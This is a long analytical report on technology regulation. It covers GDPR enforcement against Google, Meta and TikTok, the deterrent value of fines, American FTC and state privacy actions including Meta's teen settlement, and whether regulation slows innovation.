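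These figures show that Europe is behind, but not that regulation is the reason. Some of the best evidence for another cause, a shortage of venture capital, is in *Europe's Innovation Lethargy Should Be a Lesson of What Not to Do*, published by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation. It notes that DeepMind struggled to raise money from cautious European investors before Google bought it in 2014. The GDPR did not apply until 2018. European pension funds manage about $9 trillion and put 0.018 per cent of it, or roughly $1.6 billion, into venture capital. At the American rate of 1.9 per cent, they would invest about $170 billion, and repealing the AI Act would not close that gap.

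A defender of the view could answer that investors stay away partly because regulation makes European start-ups less profitable. Draghi makes a similar point about fragmentation, arguing that Europe lacks venture capital partly because companies that see little room to grow don't seek much of it. Language differences also matter, and reforming technology law will not remove them. Bradford points out in Tech Policy Press that the EU has 24 official languages.

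Vance also warned that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blaming it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture means that a regulator or legislature serves the industry instead of the public.

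By August 2026 Sacks had left that post and was accusing Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) replies in its headline that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That answers Vance's claim that excessive regulation "could kill" the industry, but not the argument about competition, because an industry can thrive with only three companies in it.

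### Can both views be right?

Each view depends on factual claims that could turn out to be false.

| View | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Outmatched regulator | Technology makes rules obsolete before they have much effect | Regulators successfully apply older, broadly worded laws to new products |
| Outmatched regulator | Regulators learn only what developers choose to tell them | Outside testers find serious problems that a developer missed or hid |
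| Outmatched regulator | Governments go easy on companies they need | A government imposes a costly penalty on a company it relies on |
| Outmatched regulator | Companies can escape strict rules by moving or by withholding products | Companies comply and keep selling their best products there |
| Cost of regulation | Compliance hurts small companies most, even after exemptions | Start-ups hold their share of the market after a law takes effect |
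| Cost of regulation | Early rules lock in bad designs | Legislators correct mistakes before companies have built around them |
| Cost of regulation | Regulation explains much of Europe's lag | The lag is just as large where rules are light, or was there before them |

Regulation may ruin some companies while others ignore it, so the two views don't necessarily contradict each other. Suppose the invented rule that costs every company at least €1 million a year also bans a profitable use of personal data. The start-up can't afford the lawyers, so it closes or blocks European users. The large company pays for the paperwork, keeps using the data, and spends eight years contesting the fine. The rule has then removed a possible competitor without changing the behaviour of the company legislators meant to regulate.

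Both views can be true of the same company. A developer might spend millions documenting its safety procedures and then release exactly the model it would have released anyway. The high cost of complying with a rule is therefore not evidence that the rule works.

The views conflict more directly over what companies want from politicians. The AI Now Institute thinks companies use their influence to weaken regulation, and that talk of innovation is one of their main ways to do this. Sacks thinks at least one company uses its influence to get more regulation. Anthropic's record on SB 1047 fits neither account well. It first opposed the bill, then told the governor that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain of this.

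Whom a law covers also matters. Start-ups have little to fear from a bill limited to the largest developers, at least until they try to become one. Sacks's charge would fit much better against a licence that every newcomer needed before releasing a model. The closest thing to such a licence in the United States so far is the testing scheme of June 2026, which came from the administration he had advised. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls that in 2025 the administration's officials commonly held that people greatly exaggerated what AI could do.

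## Has European data protection law changed what large firms do?

Under the GDPR, large firms have redesigned products, postponed launches in Europe and stopped training AI models on Europeans' posts. The clearest changes came when a regulator was about to stop a practice or delay a product. Changes caused by a fine are much harder to find. Some cases closely resemble the critics' description of a company that pays for the paperwork, keeps using people's data and contests the fine for years.

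### From complaint to payment

People in the EU can complain to their own national regulator, even about a company based in another member state. If the case crosses borders, one regulator, the lead authority, handles it for the whole EU. Lawyers call this the one-stop shop. A case then goes through these steps:

1. The lead authority investigates. It can also open an inquiry on its own initiative.
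2. It sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, who have four weeks to object.
3. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit, votes on the dispute. Its ruling binds the lead authority.
4. The lead authority issues the final decision. This can include a fine of up to 4 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover and an order to change how the company handles data.
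5. The company can appeal to the national courts, which may put questions to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

Enforcement takes years even when regulators cooperate well. In 2020 France's Human Rights League complained about Uber on behalf of more than 170 drivers (MLex, *Uber's €825m GDPR fine follows cooperation between Dutch, French privacy watchdogs*, 2026). The Dutch regulator took the case because Uber has its main European office in the Netherlands. The French regulator, CNIL, helped with the inspections and later examined the draft decision (CNIL, *Automated decisions*). The Dutch regulator announced a fine of €825 million in August 2026.

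The European Data Protection Board can force a lead authority to be tougher. In a case about Facebook data sent to the United States, the Irish regulator proposed to stop the transfers but not to fine Meta. Other regulators objected and the Board sided with them, so in May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion. That is still the largest GDPR fine, according to CMS's *Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026).

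### Why Ireland handles so many cases

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and X, which all have their EU headquarters in Ireland, where corporate tax is low and the workforce speaks English. CMS counted about €6.1 billion in GDPR fines across Europe, and Ireland issued nine of the ten largest. A Luxembourg court had just set aside the main exception, a €746 million fine on Amazon. Uber's fine came after that count.

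Other countries can act alone when the one-stop shop doesn't apply, and they have often been quicker. France was able to fine Google €50 million in January 2019, on complaints from May 2018 (ITPro), because Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions about data. In September 2025 France fined Google a further €325 million over cookies and advertisements placed between emails. That case took three years from the complaint, according to the European Data Protection Board, and rested on separate rules that each country enforces for itself. These cases were narrower than some of the Irish ones, so the comparison somewhat favours France, but the Irish cases have still been slow. Ireland fined Meta €251 million in December 2024 over a data breach that Meta had reported in September 2018 (Data Protection Commission, 2024). An inquiry into Tinder that began in January 2020 led to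 an €11 million fine in November 2026.

### Why companies have paid so little

Ireland has imposed €4.5 billion in fines but collected barely €20 million, largely because a court must confirm each fine. If the company doesn't appeal within 28 days, the regulator asks a court to confirm the fine. An appeal automatically suspends payment, as Irish Legal News' *High Court* explains. A company facing a large fine therefore has a reason to appeal even if it expects to lose, since it keeps the money in the meantime.

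The Irish constitution reserves the administration of justice for the courts and lets other bodies exercise only "limited" judicial powers. TikTok argues that a regulator's power to impose a €530 million fine "cannot be said to be of a limited nature", according to The Irish Times' *TikTok given High Court permission to challenge €530m fine* (2025). If the courts accepted that argument, Ireland would have to redesign how it punishes companies, and other large fines under appeal would be at risk.

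### Google's location data

In 2018 consumer organisations in several countries complained about how Google collected the locations of people's phones. Part of the problem was that a user could switch off Location History, a log of where the phone had been, while a separate setting called Web & App Activity kept saving locations along with searches.

In February 2020, the Irish regulator opened an inquiry into Google's practices from 25 May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, up to that month. It announced its decision on 21 September 2026. *Google hit with €403 million GDPR fine over location tracking* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the regulator found Google had processed location data unlawfully and unfairly through two settings and kept the data for too long. Google had also failed to show that a third feature, Location Accuracy, complied. The regulator said people could have been unaware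 that Google was using their location to influence them with advertisements. It fined Google €403 million and gave it six months to comply.

Google said the case concerned "historical policies" that it had revised at various points since 2019, according to Duball's *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*. It challenged the fine in court in November, The Irish Times reported in *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026).

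Google did change how it handles location data. In 2019 it let users set their location data to delete automatically, and in December 2023 it announced that it would move Location History onto users' phones and delete new entries after three months by default. These changes came after the complaints but before the fine, so the fine cannot have caused them, though the inquiry may have. But Google made the changes worldwide and had other reasons for them, including American police demands for location records and a $391.5 million settlement with forty US attorneys general, which Privacy Laws & Business' *News in Brief* also records. The GDPR probably contributed, though nobody outside Google can say how much.

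### Would the fine have deterred Google?

Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was about $403 billion, or €350 billion at the exchange rate on the day of the fine. The fine was 0.12 per cent of that, or about ten hours of sales. The legal maximum was 4 per cent, or about €14 billion.

Its deterrent value was lower still, because a company choosing whether to break the law in 2019 would have discounted a penalty that was many years away. The following calculation values the fine as of spring 2019, in the middle of the period the regulator examined. It assumes that:

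- Google pays in full in 2030, after four years of appeals, or about 11 years after the breach;
- a payment is worth 8 per cent less for each year of delay;
- the fine has a 70 per cent chance of surviving the appeals;
- Google pays no interest on the unpaid fine;
- Google knew from the start that the regulator would catch it.

value in 2019 = €403 million × 0.7 ÷ 1.08¹¹ ≈ €121 million

The regulator examined a period of just over 20 months, so the fine was about €6 million for each month of the breach. Alphabet's revenue was then roughly €12 billion a month. If the unlawful practices raised its profits by more than €6 million a month, Alphabet gained more from them than it lost to the fine.

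Changing one assumption at a time shows what weakens the penalty most:

| Case | Value in 2019 | Per month of breach |
|---|---|---|
| Fine as imposed, paid after 11 years | €121 million | €6 million |
| Same, but paid after 15 years | €89 million | €4 million |
| Same, but paid after 3 years | €224 million | €11 million |
| Maximum fine, paid after 11 years | €4.2 billion | €206 million |

Fifteen years is a plausible assumption. In July 2026 Google lost its last appeal against a €4.1 billion EU antitrust fine imposed eight years earlier, according to The Irish Times' *EU top court dismisses Google fight against record €4.1bn EU antitrust fine* (2026). Even so, the size of the fine matters far more than the delay. Cutting eight years from the case would almost double the deterrent, while fining Google the maximum would multiply it by about 35. A court might well find the maximum disproportionate,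 but the fine could still be much larger than 3 per cent of it.

The calculation leaves out legal fees, damage to Google's reputation and claims for compensation. It also leaves out the order to change the processing, which can cost a company much more than the fine.

### TikTok's transfers to China

Such an order was central to TikTok's case. Under the GDPR, companies may transfer data out of Europe only if it will have essentially the same protection there, and remote access from abroad counts as a transfer. TikTok employees in China could open European users' data remotely. TikTok told the inquiry that it did not store the data in China, but in April 2025 it informed the regulator that it had stored a limited amount on servers there. The regulator opened a separate inquiry into this in July 2025.

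The Irish regulator opened its inquiry in September 2021 and issued its decision in spring 2025. It fined TikTok €485 million for failing to ensure adequate protection and €45 million for not properly telling users about the transfers, according to PPC Land's *TikTok wins delay on order blocking China data access during appeal*. It also gave TikTok six months to comply or suspend the transfers. TikTok told the High Court that the order would cost it $3 billion, according to The Irish Times' *DPC order will cost TikTok $3bn in losses, court told* (2025). TikTok had an incentive to give a high figure, but if it is even roughly right, the order would cost the company about five times as much as the fines.

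TikTok's appeal automatically suspended the fine but not the order, so the company asked the court to suspend the order too. The judge, Rory Mulcahy, agreed in November 2025. He found the evidence of TikTok's losses "robust" and the possibility of harm to people's rights "far from certain". The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Ireland's Supreme Court upheld the suspension in April 2026.

On 3 June 2026 Mulcahy ruled on the main appeal. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok decision* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a heavy defeat for TikTok on whether it had broken the law. TikTok had to show that the data would be safe in China. The regulator did not need to examine Chinese law itself and could rely on the gaps in TikTok's assessment. The ruling matters for other companies too, because regulators usually know less than the companies they regulate, and here the company bears the consequences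 if its explanation is inadequate.

But the judge also found that the regulator had wrongly refused to consider one of TikTok's expert opinions on Chinese law, and that it had not explained why TikTok's newer privacy measures, known as Project Clover, did not justify a different order. He therefore sent the order back to the regulator. Meanwhile, TikTok can keep moving European data to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*). The size of the fine is also unsettled. In July the High Court referred four questions about how to set GDPR fines to the Court of Justice, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *High Court granted TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*.

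A court can reasonably require a regulator to consider all the evidence before imposing an order worth billions. But if the transfers are as dangerous as the regulator thinks, users have gone without the protection of an order for the more than five years since the inquiry opened.

The best evidence that TikTok has changed is Project Clover, under which it is moving European data to European data centres and restricting access from China. TikTok puts the cost at €12 billion over ten years. It announced the project in March 2023, during the inquiry, but several governments were then also banning the app from officials' phones, which may have contributed to the decision.

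### Meta's advertising

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. The possible bases include the user's consent, the need to use the data to perform a contract with the user, and a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the user's rights. Meta has tried all three to justify targeting advertisements at people based on what they do online.

| From | Meta's justification | What happened to it |
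|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Personalised advertisements are part of the contract | The Board rejected it in December 2022 |
| April 2023 | Legitimate interest | The Court of Justice undermined it in July 2023 |
| November 2023 | Consent, or a paid subscription without advertisements | The Commission fined Meta in April 2025 under the Digital Markets Act |
| November 2024 | As before, with a free option of "less personalised" advertisements | The Commission pressed for a clearer choice |
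| January 2026 | A choice between sharing all data and sharing less | The Commission is to monitor how it works |

On the day the GDPR took effect, the privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained about the argument that a contract with users can justify personalised advertising without their consent. If the argument were right, any company could avoid asking for consent by writing advertising into its terms of service. The Irish regulator proposed to accept it and to fine Facebook between €28 million and €36 million for explaining it badly to users. Other regulators objected, and the European Data Protection Board overruled Ireland. The Irish regulator eventually fined Meta €390 million over Facebook and Instagram. Meta said in a blog post that the decisions did not prevent personalised advertising and concerned only its legal basis.

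Meta relied on its next legal argument for seven months. During that time, the Court of Justice held that users could not reasonably expect a free social network to use their data for personalised advertising without consent. Norway then temporarily banned the practice, and in October 2023 the European Data Protection Board ordered the ban extended across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

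Meta responded with a "pay or consent" model, which let users either agree to tracking or pay €9.99 a month (€12.99 on a phone). The Court of Justice had mentioned an "appropriate fee" as an alternative to tracking, so Meta's reading of the law had some basis. Critics replied that few people would pay to keep a right they already had. In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board advised that, in most cases, large platforms could not obtain valid consent by offering only these two choices.

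The Digital Markets Act requires a gatekeeper to offer an equivalent but less personalised service to people who refuse to let it combine their data. In April 2025 the Commission found that Meta's "pay or consent" model had not met this requirement between March and November 2024, and fined the company €200 million. Meta told investors that the changes the Commission wanted could significantly reduce its European revenue, which suggests that it was more worried about the order to change its service than about the fine. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would give users the choice of a less personalised service.

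European users now have a free way to use Facebook and Instagram with less tracking, which they did not have in 2018. The change took more than seven years. Privacy regulators and courts used the GDPR to reject Meta's justifications for tracking one at a time, but only a competition law, enforced by a single authority in Brussels, specified what Meta had to offer.

### Training AI on personal data

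Regulators have moved much faster on AI. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause plans to train its Llama models on public posts by European users, and X later agreed to suspend the use of Europeans' data to train its Grok model, according to Fortune (2024). X agreed within days of the Irish regulator asking the High Court for an urgent order.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The regulator could act quickly because OpenAI had no EU headquarters at the time, so it did not have to wait for a lead authority. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. In June 2023, Google also postponed the European launch of its chatbot, Bard, after the Irish regulator said it had not received enough information. Google launched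 Bard a month later with extra privacy controls.

AI developers probably complied faster because they wanted to launch products. A company can operate as usual while it contests a fine, but it loses customers to rivals every week that a chatbot's release is delayed.

Meta's concessions were modest, though. In December 2024 the Board advised that legitimate interest could justify training on personal data under certain conditions. Meta resumed its plans in May 2025, after a delay of about a year, with clearer notices and a simpler objection form, whereas noyb had wanted it to ask people first. The Commission has since proposed writing a more permissive rule into the GDPR.

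Regulators have had less success when they investigate after a model is finished. In September 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2024) opened an inquiry into whether Google should have assessed the privacy risks before it trained PaLM 2. Google had already replaced PaLM 2 with its Gemini models. Even if the commission finds against Google, it would be hard to remove anyone's data from a trained model.

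### Did tracking fall?

Several studies have measured whether companies tracked people online less after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. In *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (2023), Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz used records from a company that tracks visitors for online travel sites. They compared sites covered by the GDPR with similar ones outside Europe, before and after that date. The number of consumers the company could observe fell by 12.5 per cent at the European sites relative to the others.

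Consumers who still allowed tracking became about 8 per cent easier to follow, on the study's measure. Before the GDPR, some people protected their privacy by deleting cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a browser. Someone who deletes cookies every day looks like thirty different visitors in a month. If that person refuses tracking altogether, those thirty misleading records disappear, and the remaining data is more useful to advertisers. The study found that the average value of the remaining consumers rose, which made up for part of the lost revenue. People who used the new right to refuse gained privacy, but the company lost little of its ability to profile everyone else.

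Other studies found effects that were short-lived or hard to see. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 per cent for EU visitors, but use had recovered by the end of 2018. Smaller suppliers lost the most, which matters for competition. *Before and After GDPR* (Kollnig and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly two million Android apps from Britain, some from before the GDPR and some from 2020, and found little change in how many contained outside trackers. The study had no comparison group outside the law's reach, so tracking might have grown faster without the GDPR.

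Weak enforcement is a plausible reason. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) found that only 11.8 per cent of consent pop-ups on 680 popular British websites met minimal legal requirements. In an accompanying experiment, moving the refusal button to a second page raised consent by more than 20 percentage points. Around the start of 2022, France fined Google €150 million for making cookies harder for French users to refuse than to accept, and threatened a further €100,000 for each day this continued. Within months Google was introducing a "Reject all" button across Europe. Enforcement was easier because anyone could check compliance by looking at the screen.

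### Will the new procedure shorten cases?

In late 2025 the EU adopted a regulation on GDPR procedure, which will apply from April 2027. It gives the lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision in a normal cross-border case and up to 12 more in a complex one. It also standardises what a complaint must contain. The lead authority must share its view of the main issues early, so that other regulators can object before it has spent years on a draft. Simple complaints can end early if the company fixes the problem.

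TikTok's inquiry took 41 months to reach a draft, and under the longer limit it would have taken 27. But TikTok has now spent over 18 months in court, and the new regulation does not change appeals or Ireland's rule on payment. Noyb has criticised the deadlines as too long and the procedure as too complicated. It is unclear what happens to a regulator that misses a deadline because it lacks staff. The regulation will probably shorten the slowest investigations, but a faster penalty can still be too small to matter, as Google's fine was.

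### What would settle the question

Most of the evidence so far consists of announcements by companies and regulators, and studies of the web that cannot measure what Google or Meta do inside their own systems. Auditors could produce better evidence by checking what each company collected, kept and used from identical test accounts in Europe and the United States, before and after a regulator's decision. If only the treatment of the European accounts changed, European rules would be the likely cause. Explaining a worldwide change, like Google's to Location History, would require internal documents.

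Researchers could also compare a company under investigation with a rival that does the same thing but has not yet attracted a regulator's attention. This would help to separate the effect of enforcement from that of other pressures, which can be much stronger. For example, in 2021 Apple began asking iPhone users whether apps could track them. Meta estimated that this change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022, roughly twice the total fines Ireland has imposed under the GDPR.

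The most useful evidence on Meta would be the share of Europeans who choose less personalised advertising, what happens to their data afterwards, and how much less Meta earns from them. If many people choose it and Meta's revenue per user falls, the law has changed what Meta does with people's data, but if few do because the screen steers them away, Meta has changed the design of its screens more than the way it does business.

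## How has the United States constrained large firms without a general privacy law?

American authorities have collected far more money from large technology firms over privacy than Ireland has, although Congress has never passed a general privacy statute. The United States has relied instead on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private lawsuits. Much of the money has come from settlements, in which the company gives up its right to appeal. The effect on conduct is less clear, because some settlements required a company to redesign its products and others made it pay for something it had already stopped doing.

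### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Many privacy cases have been about deception, so the FTC has mostly held companies to their own promises. It is harder to bring a deception case against a company whose long privacy policy promises little.

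Most FTC cases end in a consent order, in which the company accepts new obligations, often for 20 years, usually without admitting that it broke the law. A first violation often carries no fine because the FTC Act mainly allows civil penalties for breaking an existing order or a specific rule. Some narrower statutes, such as the one protecting the data of children under 13, allow fines for a first violation. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not recover consumers' losses in court under the provision it had mainly used to do so.

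Facebook accepted such an order, without a fine, in 2012. It promised not to mislead users about privacy and to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. The FTC (2019) alleged that within four months Facebook had removed from its main privacy page a notice that apps used by a person's friends could obtain that person's data. Facebook went on sharing such data until at least June 2018, even when people had chosen stricter settings. One app gave Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, data about up to 87 million people.

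In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, and it paid after a judge approved the deal the following year. That was 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue, more than twice the GDPR's maximum of 4 per cent. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2019) pointed out that five of the six counts depended on the 2012 order. Without that order, Facebook might have paid little or nothing.

The new order also changed how Facebook made decisions. Independent directors had to form a privacy committee, and staff had to review every new product for privacy risks before launch. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to certify compliance every quarter and risked personal civil and criminal penalties for a false certificate. An outside assessor had to gather its own evidence instead of relying mainly on what managers told it.

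But the order changed little about Facebook's advertising business. It banned Facebook from using phone numbers for advertising when users had provided them for security, but the company could still collect data and use it to target advertisements. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal, including Rohit Chopra, who objected that it did little about the company's unjust gains. In 2023 the FTC accused Facebook's owner, by then called Meta, of breaking this order too, and proposed to stop it profiting from the data of under-18s. Meta challenged the FTC in court.

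The FTC has another remedy that may matter more for AI. In several cases it has made companies delete both unlawfully obtained data and the models trained on it. It did this in 2021 to Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition, and in 2022 to WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over a diet app for children. In 2023 it made Amazon's Ring delete models derived from customers' home videos that staff had viewed unlawfully. Such an order takes away what a company gained by breaking the law, however rich the company is. But these models were small and specialised. Deleting a frontier model because a fraction of its training data was obtained unlawfully would cost vastly more, and a court might find it disproportionate.

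### State laws and settlements

By June 2026, 22 states had their own privacy laws, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). California's has applied since 2020 and lets residents see the data companies hold on them, delete it, and refuse its sale. A dedicated state agency enforces the law, but its fines have been small. In September 2025 it imposed its largest up to then, $1.35 million, on the retailer Tractor Supply. The agency may achieve more with a website where Californians can make a single request for every registered data broker (a company that trades in personal data) to delete their records.

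California has obtained larger sums under its older consumer-protection laws. In 2023 Google agreed to pay the state $93 million over claims that it kept tracking people's locations after they opted out, according to a release reprinted by New Santa Ana. That is about $2.40 per Californian. The Irish fine for similar conduct came three years later and was about €0.90 per EU resident.

Illinois has a privacy law that covers only biometric data, such as face scans and fingerprints, but companies fear it more than broader laws. Since 2008, companies there have needed written consent to collect this data. Anyone whose data a company takes without consent can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional, without proving any further harm. Facebook used to scan photos to suggest the names of the people in them. About seven million Illinois users were eligible to join a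 lawsuit over this, so the damages could have started at $7 billion. Facebook settled for $650 million, and people who filed claims received roughly $400 each.

In November 2021 Facebook said it would shut down its face recognition system worldwide and delete the face templates of more than a billion people, citing uncertainty about regulation. Illinois's biometric privacy law was probably not the only reason. The company has since brought back face recognition for narrower purposes, such as detecting scam advertisements. Still, few European fines have preceded such a large deletion of personal data.

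Texas has a similar law, which only its attorney general can enforce. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over five years to settle claims about the same photo-tagging system, which it had switched off almost three years earlier. In May 2025 Google agreed to pay the state $1.375 billion to settle claims about location tracking, private browsing, and face and voice data, and said the deal required no new product changes. These settlements may still have influenced other companies. When Amazon introduced face recognition for its Ring doorbells in December 2025, it did not offer the feature in Illinois or Texas.

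### Lawsuits and juries

In September 2025 a federal jury ordered Google to pay $425.7 million, about $4 for each of the 98 million users in the case. The jury found that Google had collected data about people's use of other companies' apps after they had turned off Web & App Activity, a setting that also featured in the Irish location case. Google said it would appeal. A month earlier, another jury found that Meta had unlawfully collected sensitive data from users of Flo, a period-tracking app.

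Several of the most expensive cases of 2026 concerned children. In March a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, a total of $375 million, according to PPC Land. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm, most of it for treatment. The state also won five years of supervised reforms (New Mexico Department of Justice, 2026). The reforms apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, PBS reported, and Meta said it would appeal.

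*A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) reports that New Mexico has also won a far larger judgment against Meta, $25 billion in a privacy case arising from the Cambridge Analytica affair. The judgment amounts to roughly $12,000 per state resident, so an appeal court may well reduce it.

Companies cannot easily predict such verdicts, which gives them a reason to settle. At the same rate per resident, New Mexico's $375 million would be about $60 billion nationwide. A coalition of states took Meta to trial in California in August 2026 and argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars (Fortune, 2026). Eight days after the trial began, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories without admitting wrongdoing. Texas made a separate deal for about $1 billion. Google, TikTok, Snap and Meta had already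 settled the first federal test case brought by a school district, and the next such case is due in January 2027 (Tech Oversight Project, 2026).

### What Meta agreed to change

The multistate settlement with Meta requires bigger product changes than most American privacy cases have. According to the California Attorney General's office (*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026), users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, which only a parent can lift. Meta must hide like counts from them and offer a non-personalised feed. It must also get better at detecting children under 13, whose data the states accused it of collecting illegally.

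Meta will pay about $12 billion over ten years. If the instalments are equal, each is about 0.6 per cent of its 2025 revenue. If its rivals accept similar restrictions and payments, Meta will owe about $5 billion more and must cut the daily limit to one hour and extend the night block. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) justifies this condition by arguing that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. That is plausible, but Meta also has a commercial interest in seeing TikTok and YouTube restricted.

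Keller found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. She also argues that settlements let governments obtain changes that the First Amendment's free speech protections might stop them from requiring by law, and that the people affected have no real chance to object. The states sued under laws that legislatures had passed, and a judge approved the deal. But the approval came the day the deal was announced, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, and no legislature voted on a two-hour limit. The settlement is strong evidence that American states can compel Meta to change, but weaker evidence that they do so through public rules.

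An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. However, the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts as long as a person keeps reading, also remains.

### Why Congress has not passed a privacy law

Congress came closest to enacting a general privacy law in 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. The bill would have overridden much of California's privacy law, and Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker and a Californian, declined to support it as written. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the relevant Senate committee, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak.

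In 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House committee, proposed the American Privacy Rights Act. It would have overridden state law, which is known as preemption, and given individuals a right to sue. Republican leaders in the House opposed it. Civil-rights groups withdrew their support after the drafters removed protections against discrimination, and the committee cancelled its vote at the last minute.

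Both bills tried to give businesses the preemption of state laws they wanted in exchange for the private right to sue that many Democrats wanted. Each side could reject this compromise and still keep something it valued, since without a federal law businesses avoided a national right to sue and Californians kept their own law.

The SECURE Data Act, a Republican bill from 2026, abandons this exchange. It would let people delete their data and opt out of targeted advertising, but would preempt related state laws and leave enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general. The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, supports the bill for its single national standard and predictable enforcement (Crenshaw 2026, *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act*). Fitzgerald (2026), testifying for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, told Congress that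 weak rules with broad preemption are worse than no federal law. This argument is convincing for California and Illinois, but less so for the 28 states without a general privacy law, whose residents would gain new rights.

The bill had a hearing in June but was still in committee at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026). It will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027. A narrower children's bill, the KIDS Act, passed the House in June. It includes privacy protections for older teenagers and a national registry of data brokers. The Senate had not taken it up by 1 September, when a House subcommittee approved a separate bill requiring parental consent to process the data of children under 16 (Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026)).

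### Comparison with Europe

| Case | Time to decision | Amount | Money collected | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC and Facebook, 2019 | 16 months from the start of the investigation | $5 billion | All of it | New privacy controls, same advertising business |
| Texas and Meta, 2024 | 29 months from the lawsuit | $1.4 billion | In instalments until 2028 | Meta had already switched off the system |
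| 47 states and Meta, 2026 | 34 months from the lawsuit | $12 billion, or up to $17.1 billion | In instalments over ten years | Time limits and other restrictions for teenagers |
| Ireland and TikTok, 2025 | About 43 months from the start of the inquiry | €530 million | None while the appeal continues | Data moving to Europe, but access from China still allowed |
| Ireland and Google, 2026 | 79 months from the start of the inquiry | €403 million | None while the appeal continues | Google made several changes before the decision |

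The United States looks faster partly because its cases are timed from the lawsuit, and state attorneys general investigate before they sue. They announced their investigation of Instagram in November 2021. Counting from then, the multistate case took 57 months, longer than Ireland's TikTok inquiry.

The gap in money collected is much larger. Facebook's payment to the FTC was more than 200 times everything Ireland had collected in GDPR fines by September 2026. But this compares settlements with contested decisions. American states may also wait years for their money when Meta fights a case, as in New Mexico. And some European countries don't let companies delay payment as Ireland does. In France, for example, an appeal does not normally suspend a privacy fine.

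Changes in conduct are hardest to compare because European and American authorities have demanded different things. European regulators have made Meta offer adults a free service with less personalised advertising, which no American settlement has required. American states have made Meta limit teenagers' time on its apps, an issue the GDPR does not address.

### Evidence that would show which model binds firms more

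Florida refused to join the multistate settlement and is still suing Meta. Researchers could compare how long teenagers spend on Instagram there and in the states that settled, before and after the new limits begin. They would also need to measure time on TikTok and YouTube, since a teenager who switches apps at 10pm is not getting more sleep. If Meta applied the limits in Florida too, the settlement would have changed its behaviour beyond the states that signed it.

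Researchers could then compare how much profit per user Meta loses from these limits and from offering Europeans less personalised advertising. They should also check whether Meta breaks the same rule again within, say, five years. Facebook would have failed that test within months of its 2012 order, but the public did not find out until 2018. The new auditor could detect a similar violation much sooner, though parents and researchers may not hear about it if the states keep the reports confidential.

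## Does regulation slow innovation and favour the largest firms?

Economists have good evidence that the GDPR reduced venture investment in its first year. They have much weaker evidence that regulation caused Europe's lag in technology, and almost none for or against the claim that AI rules will do similar damage, since most of those rules are too new to have had measurable effects. Critics of European regulation often conflate these three claims.

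### Venture investment

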